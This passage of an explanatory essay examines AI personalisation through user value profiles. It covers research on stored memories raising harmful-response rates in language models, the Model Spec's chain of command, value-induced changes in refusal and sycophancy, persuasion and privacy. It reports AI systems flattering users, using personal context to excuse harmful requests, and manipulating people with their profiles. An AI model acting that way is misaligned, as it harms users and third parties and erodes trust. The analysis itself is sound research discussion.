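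The table shows the share of responses that did. Mem0 is a memory system that stores relatively abstract memories instead of detailed episodes.

| Model | No memories | Mem0 | The other four memory systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 27.1% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8% | 28.1–29.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 11.8% | 19.9% | 20.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.6% | 14.0% | 15.3–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% | 26.2–30.9% |

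The memories increased the rate of harmful responses in all 25 combinations, by 16% to 244% of the starting rate. Mem0 raised the rate least in four of the five models, but even with Mem0 the rate more than doubled for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Guo and colleagues think the memories make a harmful request look innocent by suggesting a harmless reason for it. A further experiment with GPT-4o supports this. When the researchers added harmless conversations on a single theme, harmful responses rose mainly for requests related to that theme, and stayed level or fell for others. A longer prompt alone would not produce that pattern. To counter the problem, they have the system check whether it is using personal context to excuse a request, and they report that this reduces it.

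The study tested memories of people's lives, not value profiles. Abstract memories usually did less damage, so a profile of 19 scores might do even less, but this has not been tested. A cautious design would let personal information make the system more careful but never less careful. The system could still respond differently to a user who shows signs of distress, but information about her hobbies could not lead it to drop a refusal.

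### Which rules rank above a user's values

A system needs a fixed order of authority if its rules are to apply even when they conflict with a user's values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from 29 October 2026, bases the company's order on five values, with faithfulness to human intent first. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

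The Spec adds a section on memories and other context. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adapt to what it knows about a user but should not overgeneralise, override the details of a request or reveal private information. A value profile is therefore evidence about what the woman wants, not an instruction from her. If her profile indicates that she likes thorough answers but she asks for under 300 words, the answer should be that short.

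Mowshowitz also describes how strictly the model must follow each level. The right-hand column below lists what a profile could change, as inferred from those rules.

| Level | Who can change it | What her profile could change |
|---|---|---|
| Root rules | OpenAI, by revising the Spec | Nothing |
| Developer's instructions | The developer, within the root rules | Nothing, unless the developer allows it |
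| User-level principles | The user, by saying so | Nothing until she says so |
| Guidelines | The user, even by implication | The default, such as the tone |

If a developer builds a service that discusses only visas, it can't discuss care for a user's father, however devoted to him she is. The service can tell her that it doesn't cover the subject, so that she can ask elsewhere.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

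### Who should set the limits

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends a chain of command over letting models judge what is good for society. If OpenAI trained its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of the good, it would be deciding moral questions for a vast number of people. It prefers to protect users' autonomy, even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case.

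An obvious objection is that OpenAI still writes the root rules, which no user or developer can override. The company therefore still makes some moral rulings, even if fewer, for people who didn't elect it. Its interests also differ from theirs. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals. A rule with that purpose might stop a system from discussing her father's prognosis frankly when she needs a frank answer.

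There is still a good case for limits set outside the profile. A developer can see patterns of misuse across millions of conversations, and a court can hold the developer responsible. More importantly, a model of the woman's values does not represent anyone else's interests. If she asked for help in getting her father to sign over his house, the system should not rely on her priorities to protect him.

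That argument is strongest for rules that protect other people and much weaker for rules that protect her from her own choices. The Spec seems to make a similar distinction, since Mowshowitz reads it as meaning that the model should warn a user who is making a mistake and then let the user go ahead.

Legislators could set some of the limits, and the public could help the company write others. Most participants in Klingefjord and colleagues' experiment thought such a process was fair, although the experiment covered only three requests. A user could also add her own limits, such as never contacting her employer without asking her first, and these would raise no such dispute.

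### Unintended changes and flattery

Strengthening one value can have unintended effects on behaviour besides the lower logic scores that Poole and Jahanbakhsh's judge recorded. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, measured such effects for 15 values in eight open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters. They used existing preference pairs in which only one response expressed a given value, and relabelled them where necessary so that this response was always preferred. They trained an adapter for each value with DPO and also asked for the value in the prompt.

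Models also expressed values they weren't trained for, such as innovation in models trained for creativity and fairness in models trained for justice. Their scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, so strengthening a value this way doesn't seem to reduce factual accuracy, whereas personal histories did.

Refusals of harmful requests became more common when empathy, honesty, legality or privacy was emphasised, and less common with violence or deception. Emphasising creativity reduced refusals more than either violence or deception did. A user who values creativity could therefore get a less cautious system without asking for one, which is a reason to repeat safety tests for every value adapter.

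The comparison between values is rough because the training sets ranged from 637 pairs to more than 66,000. Human annotators also found the intended value in only 38% of the sampled responses for empathy, compared with 77% across all values.

All 15 values made the models use more validating language, such as telling users that their feelings make sense. Arora and colleagues call this sycophancy, but they didn't measure whether the models agreed with false claims or praised bad plans. They cite other research in which training models to be warmer increased flattery and factual errors. The woman may well need sympathy about her father, which becomes flattery only when it replaces something she ought to hear. A personal reward model trained on the responses she liked could increase flattery, especially under strong best-of-N selection.

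### Persuasion and privacy

Arora and colleagues also cite experiments showing that language models can influence people's opinions and emotional state. A value profile could plausibly strengthen this influence, but experiments with political messages tailored to their readers have given mixed results. Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured whether responses expressed the right values, not whether they changed anyone's mind.

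A profile of someone's values can be used to persuade them. A system that knows a woman puts caring first can help her think about her father's care, but a recruiter's system with the same profile could present a job as the only way to pay for it. It could offer her ambitious colleague the same job as a route to status. A developer or auditor could test for this by running the same request with many different profiles. If the recommendation never changes and always benefits the company, but the reasons change to suit each person, the profile is probably being used to persuade. This isn't proof, because people with opposite values can have good reasons to make the same choice.

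A profile of a person's values is itself a privacy risk because it can reveal more than it states. In a survey experiment, Jiang and colleagues found that some of a person's answers about values help to predict the rest. High scores for tradition and conformity, for example, might hint at someone's religion or politics.

Removing her name may not make the profile anonymous either. Singling out one person among eight billion takes 33 bits of information, and her 57 questionnaire answers could hold up to 147 bits. Even if the true figure is far lower, her exact set of answers is probably unique, so anyone with another copy of them could match it to the profile. This calculation shows what is possible, not how often people would be identified in practice.

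A system can also disclose personal information by using it in the wrong place. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes an example from the new Model Spec in which a user confides in one conversation that she is pregnant and later asks for a message to colleagues about changing restaurants. The model should write the message without mentioning the pregnancy. By the same standard, an agent that asks its user's employer for six months should not explain that her father is ill unless she tells it to.

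Keeping the profile on her phone and sending only the target values with each request would limit what the provider sees. Over many requests, though, the provider could infer much of the profile from the targets, so it would also have to delete them after each response.
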